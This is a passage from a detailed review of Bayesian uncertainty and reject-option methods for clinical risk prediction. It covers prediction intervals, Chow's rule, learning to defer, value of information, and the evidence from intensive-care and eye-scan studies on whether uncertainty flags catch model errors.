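For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, a 95% range can describe either the probability of the outcome or the outcome itself. Sam's interval, from 1.1% to 8.5%, is a range for the probability of death. A 95% region for the outcome can only contain "survives", "dies" or both. Sam's average risk is 3.6%, so "survives" alone has a probability of 96.4% and makes up the whole region.

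That region would be the same even if Sam's interval were much wider, as long as the average risk was still 3.6%. A flag for a poorly known risk therefore has to be based on the interval around the probability, as in the clinic's case.

Sets are more informative when there are many possible diagnoses. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) add labels to the set from most to least probable until their total probability reaches the chosen level. Suppose a model gives a patient with chest pain these probabilities: muscle strain 60%, acid reflux 24%, angina 10%, a blood clot in the lung 4%, and a tear in the aorta 2%. The first three add up to 94%, so a 95% set also needs the fourth, which brings the total to 98%. O'Neill describes such jumps, which often give a set of labels more probability than its stated level.

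The set leaves out the tear in the aorta, which could kill the patient within hours. Like the bond region that left out the default, it is chosen using only the probabilities of the outcomes, regardless of the harm they would do.

### The posterior mean and the best-fitting equation

Doctors usually see a single estimate beside the interval, or no interval at all. Most clinical models give the "plug-in" risk, which uses only the best-fitting coefficients. The posterior mean averages the risk over all plausible coefficients, which changed the decision in the earlier biopsy example. If treatment is worthwhile above a risk of z, Sadatsafavi and Riley write the net benefit of treating someone with risk p as:

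NB(p) = (p − z) / (1 − z)

The benefit is linear in p, so the expected benefit depends only on p's posterior mean. A doctor who must decide now should treat if that mean is at least z.

Averaging risk over the posterior pulls predictions towards 50%. If the log-odds have mean μ and standard deviation σ, we can approximate the average risk by calculating μ / √(1 + πσ²/8), where π ≈ 3.14, and converting the result from log-odds to a risk. For Sam, this gives 3.7%, close to the exact posterior mean of 3.6% and above the plug-in risk of 3.2%.

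To find out whether such differences matter, Sadatsafavi and Riley drew 500 samples each of 250, 500 and 1,000 patients from the 40,830 heart-attack records described earlier. They fitted a regression with seven predictors to each sample under each of four priors, then compared the two kinds of prediction on the remaining patients at treatment thresholds of 2%, 5% and 10%. Their score was the gain in net benefit over the better of treating everyone or no one, divided by the share of patients who died.

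The posterior mean scored higher in all 36 combinations of prior, sample size and threshold, although one difference was within the simulation's noise. With 500 patients and a 2% threshold, the average score rose from 0.0253 to 0.0303. That is equivalent to about 3.5 extra correct treatments per 10,000 patients, with no increase in unnecessary treatments.

The gain was larger in small samples. At the 2% threshold, a plug-in model with a flat prior would have needed 520 patients to perform as well as the posterior mean did with 250. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that mildly limits extreme predictions, it would have needed 327. A hospital with many thousands of patients should expect little difference.

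In 4,500 further simulations with synthetic data, the posterior mean did better at low and middle thresholds but worse at the highest one, with every prior and every sample size. In the smallest samples with a flat prior, the score at the highest threshold fell from 0.095 to 0.082. A likely reason is that most of the simulated risks were below 50%, so averaging raised them. Raising them helps at a low threshold, where an overfitted model tends to underestimate risk, but hurts at a high one, where the model already overestimates it. The argument for the posterior mean depends on the posterior being right, which it may not be in a small sample.

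In the simulations, the equal-tailed 95% intervals contained the target risk 92% to 96% of the time. But when the model lacked some of the real predictors, the target was the best risk estimate it could have given, not the patient's true risk, so this check could not detect errors caused by missing predictors.

Sadatsafavi and Riley chose equal-tailed intervals for practical reasons. A hospital's software can compute the endpoints on the log-odds scale, as μ ± 1.96σ, and convert them into risks. A highest-density region is generally shorter, but it needs a numerical search for each patient and is not the standard way to report a Bayesian result. These are good reasons to use equal-tailed intervals for a regression, whose risks have a single peak, but not for the bond. The study did not compare how the two types of interval affect decisions.

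### Regions from several priors

Sam's results also depended on the prior. Across all the methods in the study, the estimate ranged from 3.2% to 5.0%, on both sides of a plausible 4% threshold for treatment. Caprio and colleagues address this problem with an imprecise highest-density region, which is the smallest set that has a probability of at least 95% under each of several models. The models can differ in their priors, likelihoods or both.

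In practice, Caprio and colleagues compute the ordinary highest-density region for each model and take the union. Suppose two models forecast a patient's blood glucose as 140 and 150 mg/dl, each with a standard deviation of 10. Their separate 95% regions are about 120 to 160 and 130 to 170, so the combined region is 120 to 170. Any weighted average of the two forecast distributions gives this region a probability of at least 95%, so nobody has to decide which model to trust more. A slightly smaller region, 123 to 167, would also have at least 95% probability under both models. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter region exists, but finding it would take much more computation.

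In tests of the method on simulated race cars, several Bayesian neural networks predicted each car's path. The 95% regions contained the car's entire path over the predicted stretch 94.8% of the time, compared with 82.6% for a baseline that averaged the networks' predictions into one bell curve. Tests on images examined measures of uncertainty but not the regions.

The medical test used simulated patients with diabetes. Every five minutes, a controller chose an insulin dose using the networks' range of predicted glucose levels. The networks had learned from data without meals, but in the test the patients ate. Caprio and colleagues measured the share of time that glucose spent below 70 or above 300 mg/dl. Compared with the baseline, this unsafe time changed as follows:

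| How the networks differed | 90% regions | 95% regions | 99% regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | 2.3% less | 3.5% less | 5.2% less |
| Architectures | 0.5% less | 3.8% more | 4.4% less |

These changes are relative, so if patients had spent 10% of their time at unsafe levels with the baseline, a 3.5% reduction would bring that to 9.65%. The effects are small and one of the six is in the wrong direction, so the test is weak evidence that the method would help real patients. The "several priors" in the first row were different random seeds for the same network, not competing medical assumptions.

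Caprio and colleagues attribute the improvement to wider, more cautious regions, but their regions can also be narrower than the baseline's. If the two glucose forecasts were 130 and 170, the combined region would run from about 110 to 190, while the baseline's region, based on a single bell curve, would run from 91 to 209.

*Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (2025) shows that a method based on sets of probabilities can produce exactly the same regions as classical conformal prediction, which appears to correspond to allowing every possible prior.

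The main practical obstacle is the computation needed to fit so many models. Five priors and five likelihoods would require 25 Bayesian neural networks, and *Credal deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2024) describes this computation as a serious limit on practical use. For a regression, though, fitting a few extra priors takes very little computation. The four priors in Sadatsafavi and Riley's comparison gave Sam intervals of 1.1% to 8.5%, 1.3% to 9.1%, 1.4% to 9.0% and 1.9% to 9.9%. Combining them in the same way gives 1.1% to 9.9%, only slightly wider than any one of them. All four models used the same 500 patients and the same seven predictors, so the combined range allows for a poor choice among these priors but not for unusual patients or a missing predictor.

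## From an interval to a flag

To act on Sam's interval for the risk of death, 1.1% to 8.5%, a hospital needs a rule for deciding which predictions to flag and a plan for the flagged patients, such as a further test or a second doctor's opinion. Three kinds of rule are in use, and they can flag quite different patients.

### The rules in use

The most common rule gives each prediction an uncertainty score, such as its variance or entropy, and flags the prediction if the score exceeds a cutoff. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that using a single cutoff assumes the score is equally reliable for every kind of case. Separate cutoffs for different groups avoid this assumption, but setting them takes more data.

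For a yes-or-no outcome, total variance and entropy are both highest at a risk of 50% and fall towards 0% and 100%, so they rank patients in the same order. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that both are the expected loss of the best available prediction, variance under squared error and entropy under logarithmic loss. Epistemic variance ranks patients differently. It distinguishes Anna from Ben, but it is zero for a patient whose risk is known to be exactly 50%, so it would not flag that patient.

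A prediction can also be unreliable because the patient is unlike anyone in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues call withholding such a prediction "novelty rejection". They call it "ambiguity rejection" when the case is familiar but the model still cannot recover the right answer. Models that only learn to tell ill patients from healthy ones usually don't measure how unusual a patient is. A hospital that uses one may need a separate detector for unusual patients, and can then flag anyone who is unusual or whose prediction is ambiguous.

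Another rule flags a patient when the interval includes the threshold risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Riley and colleagues describe a study in which Fanconi and colleagues estimated cancer patients' risk of needing acute care after starting chemotherapy. Fanconi and colleagues suggested gathering more information on everyone whose interval included 20%. A doctor can also look at how much of the posterior lies on each side of the threshold, and Riley and colleagues think a split of 60% to 40% might justify gathering more information.

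Under this rule, an interval's width matters only if it could affect treatment. Doctors sometimes prescribe statins above a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease, and *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* suggests that an interval from 30% to 95% might be acceptable, but one from 5% to 30%, which includes the threshold, might not. The paper also works through a model of foot ulcers in people with diabetes, with treatment at a risk of 6%. If researchers built the model from 453 people, a patient with a true risk of 49% would have an interval from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every patient's interval to 10 percentage points would take 9,126 people, but it wouldn't change this patient's treatment, because the whole of the wider interval is above 6%. For a patient with a true risk of 6.3%, only an extremely large sample would show whether the risk is above the threshold.

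A clinic can also flag the most uncertain k% of cases. This suits a clinic with a fixed number of specialist appointments, because it sets the workload in advance. But it flags the same share of patients in a month of easy cases as in a month when a new disease arrives.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, derives the cutoff from the cost of withholding a prediction. Suppose a correct prediction costs 0, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs c. If the most probable answer has probability p_max, predicting it costs 1 − p_max on average, so the model should abstain when

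1 − p_max > c

With c = 0.2, the model predicts "ill" if the probability of illness is above 80%, predicts "healthy" if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. If c is 0.5 or more, the model never abstains, because predicting the more likely of two answers has an expected loss of at most 0.5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the rule does not need exact probabilities. With c = 0.2, for example, probabilities of 88% and 96% both lead to the prediction "ill".

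The same reasoning works when some mistakes are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) sets out the general rule, in which the model abstains when even the best prediction has a higher expected loss than abstaining. Suppose the loss is 9 for missing an illness, 1 for a needless treatment, and 0.3 for sending the patient to a specialist. For a patient whose risk of illness is p, the expected loss is 9p without treatment and 1 − p with it. The doctor should then send home patients with a risk below 3.3%, treat those above 70%, and send everyone else to the specialist.

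The penalty for abstaining is often hard to set, because a specialist's time and a missed illness are measured in different units. A hospital can instead set a maximum error rate for the predictions it keeps and keep as many as possible, or set a minimum share to keep and minimize the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same strategy as Chow's rule, which is to rank cases by expected loss and abstain on those above a single threshold. Cases exactly at the threshold may need a random draw. Flagging the top k% is therefore equivalent to Chow's rule with an unstated penalty, as long as the hospital ranks patients by expected loss and not another measure of uncertainty.

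The main weakness of Chow's rule is that it assumes the model's probabilities are correct. If an overconfident model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 85%, a hospital with c = 0.2 will keep those predictions even though their average loss is 0.4. For this reason, Hendrickx and colleagues advise against the rule when the probabilities are only estimates. They prefer to choose the cutoffs from the model's true and false positives on real data.

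### Error against the share of cases kept

To judge a flag on recorded data, researchers sort the cases by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain ones step by step, and plot the error rate among the rest. (Papers on abstention call the share of cases kept the "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of an interval.) Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients and 100 wrong predictions:

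| Share flagged | Patients kept | Errors among them | Error rate among those kept | Unflagged errors as a share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 900 | 63 | 7% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 800 | 40 | 5% | 4% |
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 1% |

If the hospital flagged patients at random, the error rate among those kept would stay near 10% throughout.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. But a few confident errors can distort this figure. If the single most confident prediction is wrong, the error rate is 100% when the hospital keeps one patient and at least 50% when it keeps two. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes plotting the last column of the table instead, which counts unflagged errors as a share of all patients. The area under that curve has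 a simple formula:

area = (1 − R) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

Here a is the model's accuracy without any flags, and R is the chance that a random correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. With 90% accuracy, the area is 0.050 if the confidence scores are random (R = 0.5), 0.023 if R = 0.8, and 0.005 if they are perfect (R = 1). A model with 95% accuracy and random scores gets 0.025, almost as good as the 90% model with R = 0.8. The area depends on both the quality of the flag and the quality of the predictions, so a hospital comparing flags should look at R as well.

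The area also averages over every possible workload, but a hospital whose doctors can review 10% of patients needs only the error rate at that point on the curve. The curve leaves out what happens to the flagged patients. In the table, flagging 20% of patients halves the error rate among the rest, but 60 of the 100 errors are among the flagged patients. A doctor has to assess those patients and may do no better than the model.

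### When the width of an interval should change a decision

Chow's rule uses only the average risk, so it gives the same result for a patient with a narrow interval and one with a wide interval around the same average. To see when the width matters, suppose again that missing an illness carries a loss of 9 and a needless treatment a loss of 1. The expected losses from treating (1 − p) and not treating (9p) are equal when the average risk p is 10%, so the doctor should treat anyone whose average risk is above 10%.

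Patient A's risk is either 11% or 13%, with equal probability. Patient B's is 2% with probability 2/3 or 32% with probability 1/3. Both risks average 12%. For either patient, the expected loss is 0.88 with treatment and 1.08 without. A doctor who must decide now should treat both, even though B's interval is much wider.

Learning A's true risk before deciding would be worth nothing, because the doctor would treat at both 11% and 13%. For B, the doctor would not treat at 2%, with an expected loss of 0.18, and would treat at 32%, with an expected loss of 0.68. The average is ⅔ × 0.18 + ⅓ × 0.68 = 0.35. Learning B's true risk is therefore worth 0.88 − 0.35 = 0.53, about half the loss from a needless treatment.

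Decision analysts call this quantity the expected value of perfect information. With L(a, p) for the expected loss from action a at risk p, it is:

value = min_a E[L(a, p)] − E[min_a L(a, p)]

The first term is the loss when the doctor must choose one action for all the plausible risks, and the second is the loss when the doctor can choose after learning the risk. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* stresses that information has value only if it changes the decision. The difference between the terms is an upper limit on the value of a study, since no real study reveals the risk exactly.

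Two more invented patients show how the flagging rules come apart. C's risk is 20% or 80%, and D's is 9% or 12%, each with equal chance:

| Patient | Average risk | Standard deviation | Range includes 10% | Expected loss if the doctor decides now | Value of learning the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 1 point | No | 0.88 | 0 |
| B | 12% | 14 points | Yes | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| C | 50% | 30 points | No | 0.50 | 0 |
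| D | 10.5% | 1.5 points | Yes | 0.90 | 0.05 |

A cutoff on epistemic variance flags C first, although the doctor should treat C whatever the true risk is. Checking whether the range includes the threshold flags B and D, but learning D's true risk is worth only a tenth as much as learning B's. The share of the posterior on each side of the threshold can also mislead. B's risk is probably below the threshold, but the doctor should still treat B because missing an illness does much more harm than treating needlessly.

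Chow's rule ranks D first and A and B equally. That ranking is right if the next step reveals whether the patient is ill. A biopsy that shows this for certain would save the whole 0.88 for both A and B, so at a cost of 0.3 both should have one. A larger training dataset could at best reveal the patient's risk, which would help B but not A. The width of the interval matters when the interval crosses the threshold and the doctor can get more information about the risk or ask someone who has that information.

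Collecting more data of the same kind does not always reduce uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the outcome depends on a hidden quantity with two equally likely values. No amount of the usual data can show which value is correct, but one observation from outside the usual range can. A hospital in this position could collect records for years without narrowing the interval, even though a single measurement that it does not normally take would narrow it.

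Researchers can also average these values over many patients to decide whether a model needs more data. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, did this for a model of the risk of death, which they built from 1,000 of the heart-attack records described earlier. At a treatment threshold of 2%, the expected net benefit of using the model was 0.0006 higher than that of treating everyone or treating no one, whichever was better. With the correct risks, it would have been 0.0011 higher. The difference between these two gains is equivalent to about five more correct treatments per 10,000 patients, with no increase in unnecessary ones. For a model of ovarian cancer, *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca* found that perfect information would be worth at most about three extra detected cancers per 1,000 decisions.

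Until such information arrives, *Decision curve analysis* argues, a hospital should use a model if its estimated net benefit is higher than the alternative's, even when the difference is not statistically significant. Insisting on significance could require studies of millions of patients and would delay useful models. (For an investor who plans for the worst value in the interval, width alone can change the decision.)

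### What variance implies about the size of an error

Ruhe and colleagues give a mathematical argument for taking variance seriously. They measure error by the logarithmic loss, which is −log p̄ if the patient dies and −log(1 − p̄) if the patient survives, where p̄ is the average of the sampled risks. The variance V of those risks limits how large or small this loss can be:

1. Every sampled risk p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is never greater than p, and the average of p² is at most p̄.
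2. V is the average of p² minus p̄², so V ≤ p̄ − p̄² = p̄ × (1 − p̄).
3. Solving this for p̄ shows that it lies between ½ − ½√(1 − 4V) and ½ + ½√(1 − 4V). The same limits apply to 1 − p̄.
4. Taking logarithms gives the limits on the loss:

−log(½ + ½√(1 − 4V)) ≤ loss ≤ −log(½ − ½√(1 − 4V))

If the variance V is 0.16, the average risk must lie between 20% and 80%, so the loss is between 0.22 and 1.61. If V is 0.01, the average can be anywhere from 1% to 99%, so the loss can be anywhere from 0.01 to 4.6. If V is 0, the loss has no upper limit.

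Ruhe and colleagues conclude that uncertainty can prevent predictions with very high losses. The mathematics is right, but it limits the loss only for uncertain predictions, whose average is forced towards 50%. The largest possible losses come from low-variance predictions, which a variance flag does not catch. They acknowledge that a poor approximate posterior or mislabelled records can lead to confident errors.

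The limits are also loose for most patients. A variance of 0.16 means a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. With Anna's variance of 0.0115, the loss could be as high as 4.5. Ruhe and colleagues also tested their model on intensive-care records to see whether low variance goes with low loss in practice.

### Learning to defer

A flag usually passes the case to a person, and whether this helps depends on how good that person is at such cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. An ordinary flag sends these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain prediction. If the doctor knows some other illness very well, the model should hand over cases of that illness more often than it would based on its uncertainty alone.

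Their method, learning to defer, trains the model and the flag together to make the whole system as accurate as possible. For each past case i, s_i is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it predicts. The training minimises

Σ [(1 − s_i) × (model's loss on case i) + s_i × (person's loss on case i + γ)]

where γ is the cost of the person's time. Ordinary abstention replaces everything in the last bracket with a constant. Madras and colleagues prove that this makes it a special case of learning to defer, for a person who is equally good at every case.

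The researchers tested the method on criminal records, to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and on health insurance records, to predict whether patients had other serious illnesses. A second neural network, given some information the model lacked, simulated the human decision-maker. In one test, the researchers also made this simulated decision-maker unreliable for certain groups by reversing 30% of its decisions about younger defendants or male patients.

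On the criminal records, the unreliable simulated person was less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two did better than either alone. Learning to defer was more accurate than ordinary abstention at every share of cases passed to the person. On both datasets, it passed on fewer cases from the group where the person was unreliable.

These results show that the method can exploit differences in skill, but the test was favourable to it. In the test on criminal records, the simulated person knew which defendants had committed a violent new offence, which revealed that they had reoffended. The person's pattern of errors also stayed fixed, whereas a real doctor learns, gets tired, and may react to the flag. To train such a system, a hospital needs records of what its doctors would have decided without the model. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from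 many people, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes, but a pooled record would miss the strengths of a particular doctor.

### Whose costs set the cutoff

All these rules require someone to decide how bad each mistake is. If a missed illness is k times as bad as a needless treatment, the treatment threshold is 1 / (1 + k). *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a 5% threshold treats a missed illness as 19 times as bad as a needless treatment. The 2% threshold in the heart-attack example implies a ratio of 49 to 1. A programmer who builds a threshold into a model makes this judgement for every patient.

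Patients can reasonably disagree about how many times worse a missed illness is than a needless treatment, so two patients with the same posterior may not both need a flag. Patient B's risk is either 2% or 32%. If B puts the ratio at 9 to 1, the treatment threshold is 10%, and B needs a flag because more information would be valuable. If B is more afraid of the illness and puts it at 60 to 1, the threshold is 1.6%, and B should have the treatment at either risk. If B dreads the side effects and puts it at 2 to 1, the threshold is 33%, and B should decline at either risk. Neither of these last two cases needs a flag.

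This is a strong argument for showing the doctor and patient the risk and its interval, and letting them choose the threshold together. Alternatively, a clinic could ask patients about their preferences beforehand and set each patient's threshold from the answers, much as investment firms ask clients how much risk they will accept. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a form of Chow's rule that can accommodate this, in which the cost of abstaining varies from case to case.

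In practice, it is hard to find out what patients want. Many people have never thought about how many needless treatments they would accept to avoid one missed illness, and their answers may depend on how the doctor phrases the question. A clinic therefore still needs a sensible default threshold. Personal thresholds also demand more of the model, which can be precise enough for one patient's decision but not for another's, even if both have the same estimated risk. In the foot-ulcer example, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* concludes that 453 people are enough for a threshold of 6%, but notes that a threshold of 20% might need a larger sample.

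## Tests on recorded patient data

Hospitals have records of many patients whose outcomes they know, so researchers can test a flag without involving doctors. They train a model on some of the records, use it to predict the outcomes in the rest, and check whether the most uncertain predictions were the wrong ones.

### Referring uncertain eye scans

One of the first medical tests of this kind concerned diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Leibig and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate how uncertain a network was about each photograph of a retina. When they referred the photographs with the highest estimated uncertainty to a specialist, the network was more accurate on the rest.

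Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a standard test in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. Experts graded each photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). The network predicts whether the grade is at least 2, the point at which international guidelines recommend a visit to an eye specialist. About 19% of the 42,670 test photographs reach that grade. The researchers average the probabilities from several sampled networks and use the entropy of the average to measure uncertainty. They then refer a growing share of the most uncertain photographs and measure performance on the rest, as in the error curve described earlier.

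Two other versions are harder. In one, the network trains only on grades 0 to 2 and is tested on 3,524 photographs of more severe disease. In the other, it trains on photographs from the United States and is tested on 2,929 from India, which were taken with different equipment and are much noisier. A useful uncertainty measure should place the unfamiliar images that the network misclassifies among the first to refer.

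Band and colleagues rank images by total uncertainty, measured as entropy, because noise and lack of knowledge can both cause errors. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) uses the same measure in a Bayesian model of intensive-care deaths. But for a yes-or-no diagnosis, this entropy depends only on the average predicted probability, and an ordinary network also produces a probability. So a rise in accuracy when uncertain images are removed doesn't show that the Bayesian part of the model helped. To find out, researchers have to repeat the test using an ordinary network's confidence.

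Like other error curves, the test leaves out how well the specialist does on the referred cases. *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making* (2023) takes this into account in a study of depression. Several teams of experts separately labelled 813 hospital discharge summaries and disagreed about roughly 10% of them. The researchers estimated the model's uncertainty with Bayesian methods and also predicted which summaries the experts would disagree about. Using both to decide which cases to refer improved the results. This approach resembles learning to defer, because cases that experts disagree about are poor ones to refer to a single expert.

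### Intensive-care deaths

Ruhe and colleagues tested their Bayesian neural network on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The network used 25 features, such as age, blood pressure and potassium, to predict whether a patient would die during the stay. On 9,237 stays held out for testing, the most uncertain fifth of predictions had about 20 times the loss of the most certain fifth. Within the most certain fifth, the AUROC was close to 1.

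Even a model with perfect probabilities could show a gap this large. Suppose a model correctly gives a risk of 0.5% to everyone in its most certain fifth and 40% to everyone in its most uncertain fifth. The average logarithmic loss is 0.031 in the first group and 0.673 in the second, which is 21 times as high. The second group's loss is high because nobody can tell which 40% will die. The 20-fold gap therefore shows that the flag usefully separates patients with a clear outlook from those without one, but the model's probability alone might do the same.

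Ruhe and colleagues made this comparison in their supplement, using an ordinary network's output as the plain measure of confidence. The Bayesian measure had no clear advantage for finding errors. The Bayesian standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.837 for ranking wrong predictions above right ones, compared with 0.797 for plain confidence. Plain confidence did better, with 0.377 against 0.326, on another metric that depends more on how many of the flagged predictions are wrong.

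The Bayesian network's uncertainty also helped identify the patients for whom a different model, built from decision trees, had high losses. The tree model had a lower total loss than the network, so Ruhe and colleagues suggest that a hospital could use the tree model for predictions and the network only to flag uncertain cases. They did not know why the network's uncertainty was informative about the tree model's losses. One plausible reason is that some patients' survival is hard for either model to predict from the available measurements.

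### Disagreement among patients with the same risk

Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024) came to a much more negative conclusion from the same database in *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*. They used transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict deaths from data on the first 48 hours of 21,139 intensive-care stays. One version had two Bayesian layers, and the other was an ensemble of 33 networks. Both predicted well, with an AUROC of 0.862 for the Bayesian version and 0.868 for the ensemble, close to the 0.870 of the best earlier model on this benchmark. Both were also well calibrated after an adjustment.

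The researchers then removed the half of the patients whose predictions were most uncertain and measured how much the AUROC changed. They used three measures of uncertainty. The first was the entropy of the average prediction. The second was mutual information, which is that entropy minus the average entropy of the sampled models' separate predictions. It is zero when all the sampled models agree. The third was the variance of the sampled log-odds.

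They also repeated the test after removing the link between disagreement and predicted risk. To do this, they sorted patients into groups with similar predicted risks and compared levels of disagreement only within each group. The AUROC changed as follows:

| Measure | Ensemble | Bayesian network | Ensemble, similar risks | Bayesian network, similar risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | +0.075 | +0.073 | – | – |
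| Mutual information | +0.056 | +0.037 | +0.014 | +0.002 |
| Variance of log-odds | −0.056 | −0.092 | +0.006 | −0.003 |

Entropy, which does not measure how much the models disagree, did best. Mutual information helped too, but almost all of its benefit disappeared among patients with similar risks.

This is because the same disagreement in log-odds produces a larger difference in predicted risk near 50%. Two models that differ by one unit of log-odds give risks of 38% and 62% around a risk of 50%, but 0.6% and 1.6% around a risk of 1%. Mutual information is therefore usually highest for patients whose risk is near 50%, and removing those patients raises the AUROC whether or not the disagreement is informative. The variance of the log-odds was instead highest for the clearest cases, so removing them lowered the AUROC.

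Lindenmeyer and colleagues conclude that both methods badly underestimate epistemic uncertainty. They argue that training rewards a network for fitting the data but does nothing to preserve a range of possible answers where there are no data. Networks built from the usual units also tend to join known points with nearly straight lines. In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a network on clusters of points that alternated between high and low values, then removed some clusters. The network drew a line across each gap. If every network in an ensemble draws the same line, their predictions will agree even for a patient whose combination of symptoms was not in the training data.

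This can happen, but it doesn't always. Djupskås and colleagues found that separately trained networks disagreed inside a gap in the data, although their networks were small and had only one input.

The test on patients with similar risks is also weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfect posterior would give nearly the same result. With a perfect posterior, a patient's chance of the outcome depends only on the average of the sampled risks, as it did for the clinic's next patient. Among patients with an average risk of 20%, one in five would die whether disagreement was high or low. Removing either the high-disagreement or the low-disagreement group would therefore leave the AUROC the same.

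The test shows that disagreement between the networks adds little information beyond the average risk when the aim is to find errors among ordinary patients. A hospital that only wants to catch such errors can use plain entropy. Lindenmeyer and colleagues did not test any actual group of unfamiliar patients, so the test does not show whether the networks would be overconfident about them.

### Unfamiliar patients

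Ruhe and colleagues left 7,821 newborns out of the training data, then tested whether the Bayesian network was more uncertain about them. They replaced features that would easily identify newborns, such as age and weight, with the average values from the training data. The network's uncertainty was still about 230% higher for newborns than for other patients. Using this uncertainty to distinguish newborns from other patients gave an AUROC of 0.759, while using the ordinary network's confidence gave 0.498, which is no better than guessing.

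With an AUROC of 0.759, a cutoff that flagged 10% of adults would flag only about 39% of newborns if the uncertainty scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) later found a smaller advantage on the same database, using an ensemble of five networks to tell newborns from adults. The AUROC was 0.701 for plain confidence and 0.752 for mutual information. Plain confidence may have done better here than in the earlier work because averaging several networks pulls the prediction towards 50% when they disagree, so the average reflects some of the disagreement.

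The model that is best at detecting patients unlike those in its training data may not be the best at predicting deaths. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compared several methods after training on 40,406 intensive-care records. A Bayesian neural network with a simplified weight structure was the best at identifying newborns as unlike the training patients. An ensemble was better at predicting deaths among patients similar to those in the training data, with an AUROC of 0.929. Its logarithmic loss was 0.300, compared with 0.433 for the Bayesian network. Among the newborns, 1.1% died, compared with 8.4% of the main group, so a patient can differ from the training data without being at unusually high risk.

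Newborns are also an easy test because they differ from adults in many ways. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used groups with less obvious differences, such as patients of one ethnicity, patients with planned admissions, or patients with epilepsy or kidney failure. They left one group at a time out of the training data, then checked whether uncertainty was higher for that group. They tested dropout, Bayes by Backprop, several kinds of ensemble and ordinary networks on MIMIC-III and a second database with records from many US hospitals.

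The models could reliably pick out only one group, newborns. Two simpler methods, which directly measure how unusual a patient's data are, also struggled with the other groups, but less badly.

Some of these failures may be harmless. If patients with planned admissions have similar measurements to other patients, there is little reason to expect a model to be less certain about them. The failures on corrupted data are harder to excuse. Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty machine or a typing error might. Most models became more confident as the error grew, and using their uncertainty to identify the corrupted records worked worse than guessing.

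Bayes by Backprop was one of the few methods that avoided this, but it was poor at the main task, predicting deaths. Its AUROC on MIMIC-III was 0.628, compared with 0.847 for an ordinary network and 0.835 for logistic regression. Ulmer and colleagues gave it 588 features, whereas the 2019 study used 25, and they suspect that its prior was too simple for so many.

The positive results from 2019 and the negative ones from 2024 are compatible. Ruhe and colleagues looked at all patients together, where uncertainty and predicted risk are closely linked, and at newborns, who are very different from adults. Lindenmeyer and colleagues removed the link with risk and looked only at patients similar to those in the training data. The one direct conflict concerns ethnic minorities. Ruhe and colleagues found that their network was 130% more uncertain about African American patients when it was trained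 without them, whereas Ulmer and colleagues found that uncertainty did not distinguish patients by ethnicity. The studies used different features and models, which may explain the conflict. It could also arise because a few patients with very uncertain predictions can raise a group's average a lot even when most of the group does not stand out.

### Silencing doubtful predictions in the emergency department

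A hospital can hide a doubtful prediction instead of marking it. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with records from emergency departments at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. A separate model, the auditor, decided which of these predictions to hide.

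No clinicians took part. The researchers took each clinician's original decision from the records and used two rules to simulate the response to a prediction:

1. The clinician always accepts the prediction if the patient is elderly, takes many medicines, has at least five chronic conditions or has a severe complaint. For other patients, the clinician accepts it 20% of the time.
2. The clinician changes a decision only if the model predicts a worse outcome, and never becomes less cautious.

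Brown and colleagues tried three auditors. The table gives the AUROC for two of them, one that looked for likely errors and one that looked for high uncertainty:

| Decision | Model alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Likely errors hidden | Uncertain predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 | 0.773 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 | 0.807 |
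| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885 | 0.916 |

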